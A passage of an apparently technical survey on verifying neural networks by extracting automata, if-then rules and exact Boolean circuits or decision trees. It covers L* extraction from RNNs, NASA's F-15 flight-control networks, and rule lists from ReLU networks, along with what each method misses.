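Every counterexample is real, because the program has checked it on the network. Acceptance is much weaker evidence, because an automaton can match the regions without matching the network. *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022) shows how often this happens. Without two safeguards, the program usually accepted L*'s first proposal, typically an automaton of about two states for a language that needed five or ten, and average fidelity was between 54% and 75%. One safeguard is a large first split, which cuts the space along ten dimensions into as many as 1,024 regions. The other is a check on a few extra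 strings. The safeguards don't always help, and in 2017 one of 54 extractions that used the large first split still ended with two states for a five-state language.

### Sizes of the automata

The method works well on networks that have learned a simple language correctly. Weiss and colleagues first tested it on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over the symbols 0 and 1 that includes the even-even language above. The program extracted the correct automaton for each in under two seconds.

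The extended version reports on 180 networks trained on 30 random languages whose smallest automata had five or ten states, with a 30-second limit on each extraction. In every group of networks that had learned perfectly, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on all test strings. In the group that had learned worst, with an average accuracy of 91%, the automata averaged 68 states, although ten are enough for the intended languages, and their fidelity to the networks was about 90%.

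An older method by Omlin and Giles (1996) fixes the regions in advance by dividing each dimension into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per dimension, a vector of 50 numbers gives 2⁵⁰ regions, about a million billion. When Weiss and colleagues ran this method on GRUs with 500 numbers per layer, trained on ten-state languages, it produced unfinished automata with about 82,000 states. These matched the networks on all strings of ten symbols, but their coverage of 50-symbol strings was zero. The new method found ten-state automata for the same networks in about 12 seconds.

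### Errors in networks with perfect scores

Three networks in the 2017 experiments classified every training and test string correctly, but the program could not finish extracting an automaton from any of them within 400 seconds.

| Language | Symbols | Training strings | Test strings | Last automaton | String wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 38 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 134 states | 25.net |
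| Digits 1 to 5 in order | 31 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 118 states | aca11 |
| Bracketed lists | 8 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 441 states | [0,F |

The string 25.net has no @ sign, and [0,F has no closing bracket. (The printed definition of an email address also requires a letter at the start, but Weiss and colleagues list 0@m.com as valid, so the leading digit in 25.net may not be a mistake.)

In the digits language, each of the digits 1 to 5 must appear at least once and in order, with any number of lowercase letters around them. The smallest automaton has seven states, six for the last digit reached (from none to 5) and one for strings that have broken the order. L* proposed this automaton after 9.5 seconds. On aca11, the automaton stays in the start state for the letters, moves to the next state at the first 1 and stays there at the second. It correctly rejects the string because the digits 2 to 5 are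 missing, but the network accepts it. The program took another 85 seconds to find this string.

L* then had to discard the correct automaton for the language because the network classified some strings differently. Twelve more counterexamples followed, each made up of a few letters and then 11. The network accepted four of them, including blw11, and rejected eight, including dnm11, with no obvious pattern. The automaton grew to 118 states to fit these cases.

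A fidelity test on the existing data would not have shown that the seven-state automaton was an inaccurate reconstruction of the network. The automaton gives the right answer for every string, and the network did so on all 22,000 training and test strings, so the measured fidelity would have been 100%. The zero-disagreement bound, applied to the 2,000 test strings, puts the disagreement rate below 0.15%. That may well be true for strings of the kind tested, but it doesn't rule out a disagreement on aca11.

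Weiss and colleagues found such errors in many networks with perfect scores, and they cite a similar result on a much larger scale. Gorman and Sproat (2016) trained a network on 22 million examples of how to write out numbers. It made no mistakes on 2.2 million further examples but made a few on a final test of 240,000.

The counterexamples are more useful to a safety analyst than the unfinished automata. The 134-state automaton for email addresses did little better than chance on the training strings, but anyone can quickly confirm that the network accepts 25.net as an email address.

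An analyst with a written requirement can direct the search towards violations of it. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), the requirement is an automaton that accepts all permitted strings. Whenever L* proposes an automaton that accepts a forbidden string, the program runs that string through the network. If the network accepts it too, the program has found a violation. If not, L* uses the string as a counterexample to improve its next proposal. In the experiments, this method found misclassified inputs faster than random sampling did, or than extracting an automaton and then checking it.

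### Random testing and its guarantee

An analyst who can't see the state vectors needs another replacement for the equivalence query. Angluin (1988) suggested random testing in *Queries and Concept Learning*. The program draws strings from a distribution D and compares the network with the proposed automaton on each. If they disagree on a string, the program uses it as the counterexample; otherwise, it accepts the automaton. Mayr and Yovine (2018) applied this kind of learning to neural networks in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*.

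Let ε be the rate of disagreement that the analyst will tolerate, and δ the tolerated risk of accepting an automaton that exceeds it. In round i, the program draws at least

q_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

strings. An automaton that disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of strings survives round i with a probability of at most

(1 − ε)^q_i ≤ e^(−ε·q_i) = δ/2^i.

Over all rounds, these risks add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. Each round needs more strings than the last because it gives a bad automaton another chance to pass by luck. With ε = δ = 0.01, the first round needs 530 strings and the tenth needs 1,154.

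The analyst can then be 99% confident that the program will not accept an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than 1% of strings from D. Like the zero-disagreement bound, this guarantee applies only to D and does not rule out rare failures. The program may also never accept an automaton.

The email network shows how little this guarantee can mean. Suppose D picks every character at random from the 38 symbols. Only about one string in 850,000 even ends like a valid address. If the network correctly rejects nearly all the others, an automaton that rejects everything will almost certainly pass. The guarantee will still be correct, because the two agree on more than 99% of random strings. Among six-character strings, only one in 2.1 million consists of two characters followed by .net, so 530 draws have about a 0.03% chance of including one. A random sampler that Weiss and colleagues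 ran on this network for 400 seconds found no counterexample beyond the one they had supplied.

Drawing from real addresses would make valid strings common, but malformed strings would appear only as often as people make typing errors. An attacker could choose malformed strings on purpose. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca) combines random testing with checks of a specific requirement, which directs at least some of the effort to strings the analyst cares about.

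*Extracting automata from neural networks using active learning*, published in *PeerJ Computer Science*, compares each proposed automaton with a second one learned from training examples, instead of using random testing or state vectors. The method corrects the second automaton when its output differs from the network's. The network in this study recognised the handwritten digit 1 in 28-by-28-pixel images. To turn an image into a string, the program rounded each pixel to 0 or 1 and added up each row, giving 28 numbers.

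The results were poor. The automata had between 251 and 949 states, and each took about eight hours to learn. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed 1s and false alarms, was 62%, against 98.6% for the network. Their accuracy was 90%, while a program that always answered "not a 1" would score about 89%. The largest automaton was so complex that the researchers could make out only a rough structure in its diagram.

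### Languages that no finite automaton can represent

Some simple languages are not regular, such as the set of strings with balanced parentheses, in which every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. Suppose an automaton with n states recognised this language. The n + 1 strings that consist of 0, 1, 2, … up to n opening parentheses outnumber the states, so two of them, with i and j parentheses, must leave the automaton in the same state. With i closing parentheses added to each, the first string is balanced and the second isn't, but the automaton gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

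If a network has learned to count parentheses, every automaton extracted from it must therefore omit something. (Strictly speaking, a network on a real computer has a finite number of states. But a state vector of 100 numbers with 32 bits each allows 2³²⁰⁰ of them, and nobody could read an automaton of that size.)

Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM, each on about 44,600 strings that mixed letters with parentheses nested up to 11 deep. L* produced a series of automata, most of which handled one more level of nesting than the one before. The series reached a depth of eight for both networks within 400 seconds, and the final automata had a fidelity of 99.98% on the training strings. When random sampling replaced the regions, the automata reached depths of only two and three, with fidelities of 87% and 94%. The sampler took almost four minutes to find its third counterexample for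 the LSTM.

No automaton in such a series is a reliable guide to nesting deeper than the series covers, so the natural conclusion that the network counts parentheses and would handle any depth is an expert inference. For the GRU, it would have been wrong. The ninth counterexample was an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, and the next automaton no longer recognised balanced parentheses to any fixed depth. Yellin and Weiss (2021) automated the inference with a program that turns a series of automata into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe unlimited nesting. An analyst would still have to test such a grammar on strings deeper than those that produced it.

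### Larger alphabets and transformers

The size of the alphabet seriously limits L*, because the algorithm tries every symbol after every state and fills in a table entry for each suffix. With 100 states and ten suffixes, an alphabet of 38 characters requires about 38,000 entries. A language model's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) would require 50 million.

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) describes how to extract automata that can handle infinite alphabets, such as vectors of sensor readings. The method is passive, meaning it learns from recorded runs of the network instead of querying it, so it doesn't search for counterexamples as L* does.

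Transformers, the networks behind current language models, look back at all the earlier symbols instead of passing a state vector of fixed size from one symbol to the next. The method of Weiss and colleagues therefore has no ready-made space to divide into regions. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes work from 2024 that treats transformers as black boxes, approximates their behaviour with an automaton whose states are continuous, and converts this into a finite one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a formal reduction from text-generating transformers to weighted automata, which assign each string a number, such as a probability, instead of a yes or no. The reduction requires so much computation for realistic vocabularies that nobody has yet tried it on a real transformer.

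## Rules drawn from a NASA flight-control network

TREPAN and L* both assume the network has finished learning. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a network that kept learning during flight, and engineers on the project tried to turn it into if-then rules that a reviewer could compare with the written requirements.

### A fighter with two networks

The Intelligent Flight Control project aimed to keep an aircraft controllable after damage or a failure. Its partners were two NASA centres, Boeing, West Virginia University and the Institute for Scientific Research in West Virginia. They used a heavily modified F-15 whose canards, extra control surfaces in front of the wings, could imitate wing damage by changing the airflow. In September 2003, NASA announced that the system had completed a series of evaluation flights (NASA, 2003).

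The first version of the controller relied on stability and control derivatives, which describe how strongly the forces and turning moments on the aircraft respond to a change, such as how much the nose tends to pitch up or down when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) increases. One kind of network, with fixed weights that engineers had trained before the flight, supplied baseline values. Another kind, a dynamic cell structure network, learned during the flight how the derivatives had changed, for instance because an actuator had failed.

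In *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) report that the fixed network was easier to check because engineers can work out its expected outputs within a known margin. Their sample requirements allow a maximum error of 15% and an average error below 5%. They had no comparable procedure for the learning network, which can move its neurons and add new ones, so two flights can produce different networks.

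The usual alternative to extracting rules was to test a network on data similar to its training data. *Verification and validation of neural networks* (Taylor, Darrah and Moats, 2003) describes this as one of the few methods available. Taylor and Darrah, of the Institute for Scientific Research, hoped that rules would show reviewers what the network had learned.

### Cells and centres

Each neuron in a dynamic cell structure network stores a point, called its centre, in the space of possible inputs. The inputs closer to that centre than to any other make up the neuron's cell. The cells fill the whole space, so the network produces an output for every input, however unusual. Mackall and colleagues give a simplified account in which the nearest centre determines the output.

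The network learns by moving its centres. When an input v arrives, the nearest centre w moves towards it by

Δw = ε(v − w),

where ε is a fixed fraction. If ε is 0.1, the centre covers a tenth of the distance. Neighbouring centres also move, by a fraction of their own. To keep track of which centres are neighbours, the network sets the link between the two centres closest to the input to full strength and lets other links weaken until they disappear.

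### One rule per cell

In 2004, Darrah, Taylor and Skias, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, described how to turn the cells into rules. Theirs is an internal method, since it needs to know which neuron responds to each input. It has four steps:

1. Train the network and record the cell of each training input.
2. Group the training inputs by cell.
3. Find the lowest and highest value of each input variable in each group.
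4. Write one rule per cell. Its condition is that every input variable lies between these two values. Its conclusion is the cell's class or, if the outputs are numbers, the lowest and highest value of each output in the group.

Darrah and colleagues first tried the method on the Iris data, a standard set of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each. One rule classifies a flower as *Iris virginica* if its sepals are 5.6 to 7.9 cm long and 2.2 to 3.8 cm wide and its petals are 4.8 to 6.9 cm long and 1.4 to 2.5 cm wide. They trained the network on 120 flowers and tested it on the other 30, and did this five times so that every flower was tested once. The rules gave the same answer as the network for 82% of the flowers, about 123 of the 150. The paper doesn't separate flowers that matched a wrong rule from flowers that matched no rule, so the other 18% may include gaps in coverage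 as well as wrong answers.

Later results suggest that coverage was a problem. Elsarrar (2019), in *Rule Extraction and Insertion*, a dissertation that Darrah supervised, applied the method to 517 records from a Portuguese park to predict forest fires. Elsarrar does not report the rules' coverage, but it may be possible to infer it from the accuracies in one table. The network's accuracies, for 13 sets of variables, are all multiples of 1/130, which fits a test set of 130 records, about a quarter of the total. The rules' accuracies fit only smaller totals. With eleven variables, the rules' accuracy is 0.57009, or 61 out of 107. With the two variables that worked best for the network, it is 0.65672, or 44 out of 67. If Elsarrar scored the rules only on cases for which they gave an answer, they covered about 82% of the test set with eleven variables and 52% with two.

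### Gaps in the flight rules

For the flight-control test, Darrah and colleagues used data from an F-15 simulator at West Virginia University. They trained five networks, each for a different force or moment. The one for the pitching moment had four inputs and four outputs, and the paper prints the rules for three of its cells. (Some values in the table are rounded.)

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
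|---|---|---|---|
| **If:** Mach number | 0.73926 to 0.7738 | 0.77404 to 0.78946 | 0.78455 to 0.8178 |
| Altitude (feet) | 20,271 to 21,234 | 19,860 to 20,264 | 19,206 to 19,999 |
| Angle of attack (degrees) | 2.1508 to 2.4619 | 1.8323 to 2.1414 | 1.2545 to 1.8311 |
| Sideslip angle (degrees) | −0.079 to 0.004 | −0.022 to 0.021 | −0.208 to 0.649 |
| **Then:** effect of angle of attack | 0.346 to 0.409 | 0.406 to 0.478 | 0.274 to 0.405 |
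| Effect of canards | −0.0026 to 0.0030 | 0.0032 to 0.0080 | 0.0080 to 0.0167 |
| Effect of tail surfaces | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of pitch rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At Mach 0.7739, none of the three rules applies, whatever the other inputs are. That speed is just above the upper limit for cell 1 (0.7738) and just below the lower limit for cell 2 (0.77404), and cell 3 starts even higher. The network still gives an answer because one of its centres is always the nearest. Cells 1 and 2 are also separated by gaps of about 7 feet in altitude and 0.009 degrees in angle of attack.

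These gaps are so narrow that an aircraft would cross them in moments. There are much larger gaps in the combinations of variables. At Mach 0.76, 20,000 feet and an angle of attack of 2 degrees, each value is within the overall range of the three rules, but no rule covers the combination. The rule for cell 1 applies only at higher altitudes, and those for cells 2 and 3 only at higher speeds. Each rule is a box in the four-dimensional space of inputs, and the three boxes together fill only about 8.5% of the smallest box that contains them all. If the network had more cells, their rules may have covered some of the rest.

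The empty space matters less in normal flight than one might expect from the percentage. In the simulated data, lower altitudes went with higher speeds and smaller angles of attack, so the boxes line up along a diagonal and the aircraft stays close to it. But the learning network was there to handle failures, and a failure could push the aircraft off this diagonal.

### Why boxes don't fit the cells

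A box has sides parallel to the axes, while the border between two cells usually runs at an angle. Take two input variables, x and y, and two centres, A at (0, 0) and B at (1, 1). The border is the line x + y = 1, on which every point is equally far from both centres. Suppose that the training inputs in A's cell are (0.1, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.1), and those in B's cell are (0.4, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.4). The rule for A then covers the square from 0.1 to 0.6 in both variables, and the rule for B covers the square from 0.4 to 0.9. This produces three kinds of error:

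- The point (0.9, 0) belongs to A, but neither rule covers it.
- The point (0.45, 0.5) belongs to A, but both rules cover it.
- If B's rule is left out of the printed set, A's rule still covers (0.6, 0.6), which belongs to B.

Elsarrar acknowledges that the boxes only loosely approximate the cells and can overlap, though less often when there are more variables. The mismatch is greatest for cells at the edge of the data, which extend outwards without limit. At Mach 3, for example, the network would return whatever its nearest centre represents, but the rules only cover speeds up to the highest in the training data.

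Darrah and colleagues had not yet decided how to measure the accuracy of the flight rules. They planned to check how much of the input space the rules cover and then how far the boxes differ from the cell borders. Counting how often the rules agree with the network would not work well because the rules' conclusions are ranges. For cell 3, any effect of angle of attack between 0.274 and 0.405 would count as agreement, and a rule that allowed every possible value would always agree with the network.

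### Comparing the rules with the requirements

The project had two documents to compare the rules with, a specification of software and interface requirements and an interface control document. The simplest comparison is of input ranges. Mackall and colleagues reproduce sample requirements for the fixed network that permit Mach 0.2 to 1.6 and altitudes of 5,000 to 50,000 feet, so a rule that started at Mach 0 would fall outside the limits. The three printed rules are well within them.

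Darrah and colleagues say such a rule might arise if programmers start the network with two centres at zero, because the cells may then take in values outside the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft is meant to fly. They expect the rules to reveal this, but their algorithm takes each rule's limits from the training inputs, not from the borders of the cell. If every training input is within the envelope, every rule will be too, wherever the centres are. An engineer would be more likely to find a misplaced centre by listing the centres.

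The range check can still reveal that the network has learned from inputs outside the specification. Darrah and colleagues expected this to happen after some simulated failures. Engineers could use a rule with unusual limits to identify which conditions to simulate further.

They also suggest comparing the rules with expectations that nobody had written down precisely, such as that the derivatives should change smoothly across the flight envelope. The rules can't confirm smoothness, because they give only the range within each cell. In the table, the effect of the canards rises steadily from cell 1 to cell 3, which fits that expectation, but the effect of angle of attack could drop from 0.47 to 0.28 at the border between cells 2 and 3 and the printed rules would be the same.

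The zeros in the last two rows need an expert's judgement. If the network supplies complete derivatives, the zeros mean that the tail surfaces have no effect on pitch, which would be absurd. If it supplies corrections to the fixed network's values, the zeros may mean that no correction was needed. The simulator data may also have contained only zeros for these outputs. Someone who knows the interface could quickly tell which explanation is right, and the rules are useful here because they show that person what to check. Darrah and colleagues don't report finding any faults through the comparison.

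### Exact rules and what they cost

It is possible to describe the cells exactly. An input x belongs to the cell with centre w_i if, for every other centre w_j,

|x − w_i|² ≤ |x − w_j|².

Multiplying out both sides and cancelling |x|² leaves

2(w_j − w_i) · x ≤ |w_j|² − |w_i|².

For centres A and B in the example, this reduces to x + y ≤ 1, which is easy to read. But in a network with 20 cells and four inputs, a single rule may need up to 19 such conditions, each limiting a weighted sum of Mach number, altitude and two angles. An engineer can check whether a rule allows Mach 0.1, but can't easily judge whether a limit on a weighted sum of speed and altitude makes sense.

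Darrah and colleagues had warned in 2004 that exact descriptions of the cells might be no easier to understand than the network's own weights. A later geometric method reached 100% agreement with the trained network, but Elsarrar describes its rules as hard for people to understand. Elsarrar also notes that a computer can run these rules like a fixed network and that engineers can use them to refine the readable rules.

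Darrah and colleagues also proposed running a model checker, a program that searches a formal description for violations of a requirement, on the extracted rules. If it finds no violation in the box rules, the network may still have one where those rules leave a gap. Exact rules would make the check more useful, because a finding of no violations would also apply to the network, as long as the network had not changed since the extraction.

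### A network that keeps learning

A single new input can make an exact rule wrong. In the example with centres A and B, the input (0.5, 0.4) belongs to A because its coordinates add up to less than 1. The network then receives (0.7, 0.7), which belongs to B. If ε is 0.5, B moves halfway towards it, to (0.85, 0.85). With A left in place for simplicity, the border shifts to x + y = 0.85, so (0.5, 0.4) now belongs to B, but the old rule still assigns it to A.

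Darrah and colleagues say that rules extracted from a learning network describe it at one point in time, and they suggest repeating the extraction to follow its development. A series of rule sets would help engineers study a recorded flight, but engineers can't use it before take-off to predict what the network will do after a failure it hasn't yet encountered. The zero-disagreement bound doesn't help either, because it assumes that the network in flight is the same as the one tested.

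Certification rests on a similar assumption. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, explains that under DO-178B, the American standard for airborne software, a program must behave in service as it did in testing. The paper accepts that a learning program is deterministic, so the same starting point and inputs always lead to the same result. But a controller may have to restart in mid-flight, under conditions that no test has reproduced exactly, and may then settle on a different solution. Kurd and Kelly's demand for repeatable behaviour (G3) addresses this difficulty.

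Rules for the fixed network would have stayed valid throughout the flight, but Darrah and colleagues could not use their method on it because it was an ordinary layered network with no cells.

### After the first version

In the second version of the controller, NASA replaced the dynamic cell structure network with a different type of network, so the method of one rule per cell no longer applied. The new network still learned in flight. It directly corrected the difference between the aircraft's desired and actual motion and, according to a NASA summary, did not need to estimate the aircraft's parameters.

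For this version, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues developed a tool that calculates a confidence interval around the network's output during flight. In a simulation at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, the interval was narrow until a canard failed, then widened sharply, and narrowed again as the network adapted. Unlike a set of rules, the tool can keep up with a changing network, but it only indicates how uncertain the output is. An engineer can't use it to find out what the network has learned or compare that with a requirement.

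Guidance on checking neural networks continued to include rule extraction. Taylor and Darrah (2005), in *Rule extraction as a formal method*, argued that it belongs among formal methods, which use logic and mathematics to specify and check software. Taylor (2006) devoted a chapter of *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* to rule extraction.

Elsarrar also ran the method in reverse. In this version, an expert writes the rules first, and the middle of each rule's box becomes a starting centre for the network. On the Iris data, this raised the network's average accuracy over ten runs from 92.4% to 94.7%, and the extracted rules' average accuracy from 90.2% to 94.2%. However, the experiment provides little evidence about expert knowledge, because no botanist took part and Elsarrar used rules similar to those already extracted from networks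 trained on the same data.

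## Small networks translated exactly into Boolean circuits

An exact description of the flight network's cells was hard to read because every condition limited a weighted sum of speed, altitude and angles. If every input and neuron in a network is either 0 or 1, an exact description can be written in plain logic. Adnan Darwiche's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a way to produce one. Choi, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits*, presented an early version that could handle neurons with dozens of inputs. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, extended it to neurons with hundreds of inputs.

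### One neuron as a formula

Suppose a neuron has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, with weights 2, 1 and 1, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. Input a alone is enough to reach 2. Without a, the sum reaches 2 only if b and c are both 1. The neuron therefore computes "a, or both b and c", and this formula matches its output for all eight input combinations.

A program can store the formula as a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that branches can rejoin. The diagram for this neuron tests a first and outputs 1 if a is on. Otherwise it tests b and then c.

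Rejoining branches keeps the diagrams of larger neurons small. Two partly read inputs with the same running total and the same entries left to read can share a node, because the same remaining values give both the same answer. Whole-number weights allow few possible totals, so a diagram for n inputs needs at most about n × W nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. With arbitrary weights, every partly read input may have its own total, and the bound rises to about 2^(n/2) nodes, which for 256 inputs is 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

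Rounding the weights avoids this growth. The program in *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) divides each weight by the largest one, multiplies the result by a power of ten and rounds it down to a whole number. The diagram then exactly represents the rounded neuron, not the original. Shi and colleagues tested this on single 256-input neurons that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Average accuracy was 98.6% with two digits of precision and about 97.8% with one. Each further digit made the diagrams much larger, and with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. The accuracies suggest that rounding does little harm to performance on the task, but they don't measure how often the rounded neuron agrees with the original.

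### Combining and compiling the formulas

To get a formula for a whole network, the program replaces each neuron's inputs with the formulas of the neurons that feed it. Suppose a second neuron has weight −1 for a, weight 1 for b and a threshold of 1, so that it computes "b and not a". An output neuron gives weight 1 to the first neuron and −1 to the second, also with a threshold of 1, so it fires if the first neuron is on and the second is off. Substitution gives

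(a, or both b and c) and not (b and not a).

This translation is exact but clumsy. If a is on, the output is 1. If a is off, the first neuron fires only if b is on, but then the second neuron also fires and keeps the output at 0. The output therefore always equals a, and b and c have no effect on it, although both have non-zero weights.

Compiling means rewriting the formula in a form that makes such facts easy to find. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020), an overview of this approach, describes the properties the rewritten circuit needs. Decomposability means that the parts joined by an "and" share no variables. Determinism means that no two parts joined by an "or" can be true at once.

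In a large circuit with both properties, a program can count the inputs that get a certain answer without trying them one by one, by multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or". Adding gives the wrong count for "a, or both b and c", which is not deterministic. The first part is true for four of the eight inputs and the second for two, but the sum of six counts the input with everything on twice. The equivalent formula "a, or (not a, and b, and c)" is deterministic, so its parts add up correctly to 4 + 1 = 5.

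Shi and colleagues compile networks into sentential decision diagrams, a type of circuit with stronger versions of both properties. Joining two diagrams with "and" or "or" takes a manageable amount of time, so the program can work up from the inputs one gate at a time. But the diagrams may grow at every step, and the whole compilation can still take exponential time.

### Questions that the circuit answers

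A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are. When a, b and c are all on, the smallest sufficient reason for the example neuron's decision is that a is on. That b and c are both on is also a sufficient reason, but a larger one.

The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse it. When all three inputs are on, the robustness is 2, because both a and one of b or c must be turned off. For each of the other seven combinations of inputs it is 1, so the average over all eight combinations is 1.125.

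There are 8.8 billion ways to change exactly five pixels in a 256-pixel image. A program can use a decision diagram to find the robustness, meaning the fewest pixel changes that flip the answer, without trying these combinations. At each node, it compares two routes to the opposite answer, one that keeps the pixel's value and one that changes it and adds 1 to the count. The work grows in proportion to the size of the diagram.

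Checking a claim such as "no two changes can reverse this decision" on an uncompiled network is hard in general, but logic solvers often manage it, even on networks too large for anyone to compile. Compilation works better for finding the average robustness over all inputs, because that requires counting. Bertossi and León, in *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation*, use compiled circuits to calculate Shap scores, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. This was far faster than querying the network.

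### The digit networks

Shi and colleagues applied the method to a standard set of handwritten digits, stored as 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white images. Each network distinguished between two digits. It applied a 3-by-3 filter (one set of weights reused at many positions) across the image, then a 2-by-2 filter across the results, and fed the nine remaining values to one output neuron. If each layer had a single filter, as the description suggests, the network had 59 neurons but only 25 trained numbers.

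The researchers trained the networks with a smooth activation function and then replaced it with an on-off step function. The circuits exactly match the on-off networks, but the paper doesn't report how often those networks agree with the original smooth ones.

The network for telling 0s from 1s was 98.74% accurate, and its circuit had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections. For one image of a 0, the smallest sufficient reason was three white pixels. With those fixed, the network classifies the image as a 0 for all 2²⁵³ ways of filling in the rest. Shi and colleagues filled in the rest to look like a 1, and the network still classified the image as a 0. They also created an image that looked like a 0 but was classified as a 1.

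The circuit also shows which pixels have no effect on the network's answer. Many are along the right and bottom edges, where the filters don't reach. Based on the filter sizes, the network takes input from only a 13 by 13 square, or 169 of the 256 pixels. Another block of pixels with no effect is closer to the middle. A second-layer neuron reads them, but its output never affects the answer, just as b and c had no effect in the example above.

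For telling 1s from 2s, Shi and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the circuit | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all possible images | 11.77 pixels | 3.62 pixels |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 pixels | 2.61 pixels |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 pixels | 13 pixels |

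The networks have similar accuracy, but over all possible images, reversing Network 1's decision takes more than three times as many pixel changes as reversing Network 2's. On the test images the ratio is only 1.7. This second ratio is more useful for safety, because nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images are noise that no scanner would produce. The difference is still important, since changing a single pixel reversed Network 2's answer on some test images. Network 2 also has a much smaller circuit, so having a simple exact description does not indicate that a network is reliable.

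### Exact trees from ReLU networks

Most modern networks have neurons with many possible activations, so they don't translate into Boolean formulas this way. ReLU networks allow a different kind of exact description. A ReLU neuron is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output equal to its weighted sum. As long as no neuron switches between on and off, the whole network is one linear formula. The network therefore divides the input space into regions with flat borders and applies a single linear rule within each.

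EC-DT, a method from Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, writes these regions as a decision tree:

1. Test whether the first neuron's weighted sum is positive. On both branches, do the same for every other neuron in the first layer.
2. On each branch, replace the neurons that are off with 0 and the others with their sums. The sums in the next layer then depend directly on the original inputs, and the program can test them in the same way.
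3. After the last layer, write the network's output at each leaf as a linear formula.
4. Delete the leaves whose conditions contradict each other.

For example, take a network with inputs x and y, two ReLU neurons that compute x − y and y − x, and an output that adds the two. There are four combinations of on and off, but both neurons can't be on together, because x would have to be both larger and smaller than y. Three rules remain:

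- If x is larger, the output is x − y.
- If y is larger, it is y − x.
- If they are equal, it is 0.

For yes/no inputs, the network outputs 1 exactly when the two differ.

Each additional neuron can double the number of leaves, so l neurons give up to 2^l. Ten neurons allow up to 1,024 leaves, and 59 allow up to about 6 × 10¹⁷. Many combinations of neuron states are impossible, especially when there are few inputs. For instance, five straight lines divide a plane into at most 16 regions, not 32.

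Nguyen and colleagues tested EC-DT on networks with two layers of five neurons, using 20 problems. EC-DT agreed with the network on every test case, while an ordinary decision tree fitted to the network's answers had an average fidelity between 85% and almost 100%, depending on the problem. EC-DT's trees averaged 13 rules on a problem with two inputs and 46 on a data set about forged banknotes. These counts may understate the number of regions because the researchers pruned the trees. If pruning removed regions that the data never reached, perfect agreement on the test cases doesn't prove that the pruned trees are exact everywhere.

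Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, also derive trees from a network's activations, and their prototype handles networks with image filters. They trace the path each input takes through the layers and combine the paths into one tree. The tree can be complete only if the traced inputs cover every path that matters.

### What disappears when people shorten an exact list

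*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) produces exact rule lists for small ReLU networks whose inputs are categories, such as "married" or "single". The networks had two layers, of six and three neurons. Exact lists can be too long, so Lal and Mithal measured the effect of cutting them. They compared the full list of rules for a positive answer with a shorter one that kept only the rules matching at least one training example.

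| Data set | Rules in full list | Rules kept | Fidelity of short list, all test cases | Fidelity of short list, network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car ratings | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full list for the income data is too long for anyone to review. It is about seven times as long as a list of the 1,793 distinct positive cases in the training data.

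The short list for nursery admissions lacks only 38 of the 280 rules and agrees with the network on 98.5% of test cases, yet it fails to reproduce nearly half of the network's mistakes. The shares of mistakes reproduced are rough, because the nursery network made only 32 mistakes on its test set and the car network only 13. A plausible reason for the drop is that a network is more likely to be wrong where it had no training examples, and the short list leaves out the rules for those cases. Lal and Mithal conclude that people can safely prune the lists to make them easier to understand. That may be true for someone who wants a general idea of how a model works, but not for someone looking for its faults.

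### An exact formula still needs an interpreter

An exact translation omits nothing, but it describes the network in terms of pixels, neurons and weighted sums. The three white pixels that guarantee a "0" don't correspond to anything a person would call a feature of the digit. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network had not learned the conceptual difference between a 0 and a 1, only which pixels best separate the training images. This conclusion is their expert interpretation of two diagrams showing how each pixel contributes to the network's answers, even though the circuit behind the diagrams is exact.

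Like the exact rules for the flight network, the tests in a ReLU tree are hard to interpret because each compares a weighted sum with a threshold. In an example from Seidel and Borghoff, altitude, temperature and humidity each have a clear meaning, but a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of all three.

An exact formula is easier to use when the analyst knows what its variables mean. If the pneumonia network had been small enough to translate, a doctor could have searched the formula for "asthma."

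### Networks designed to be readable

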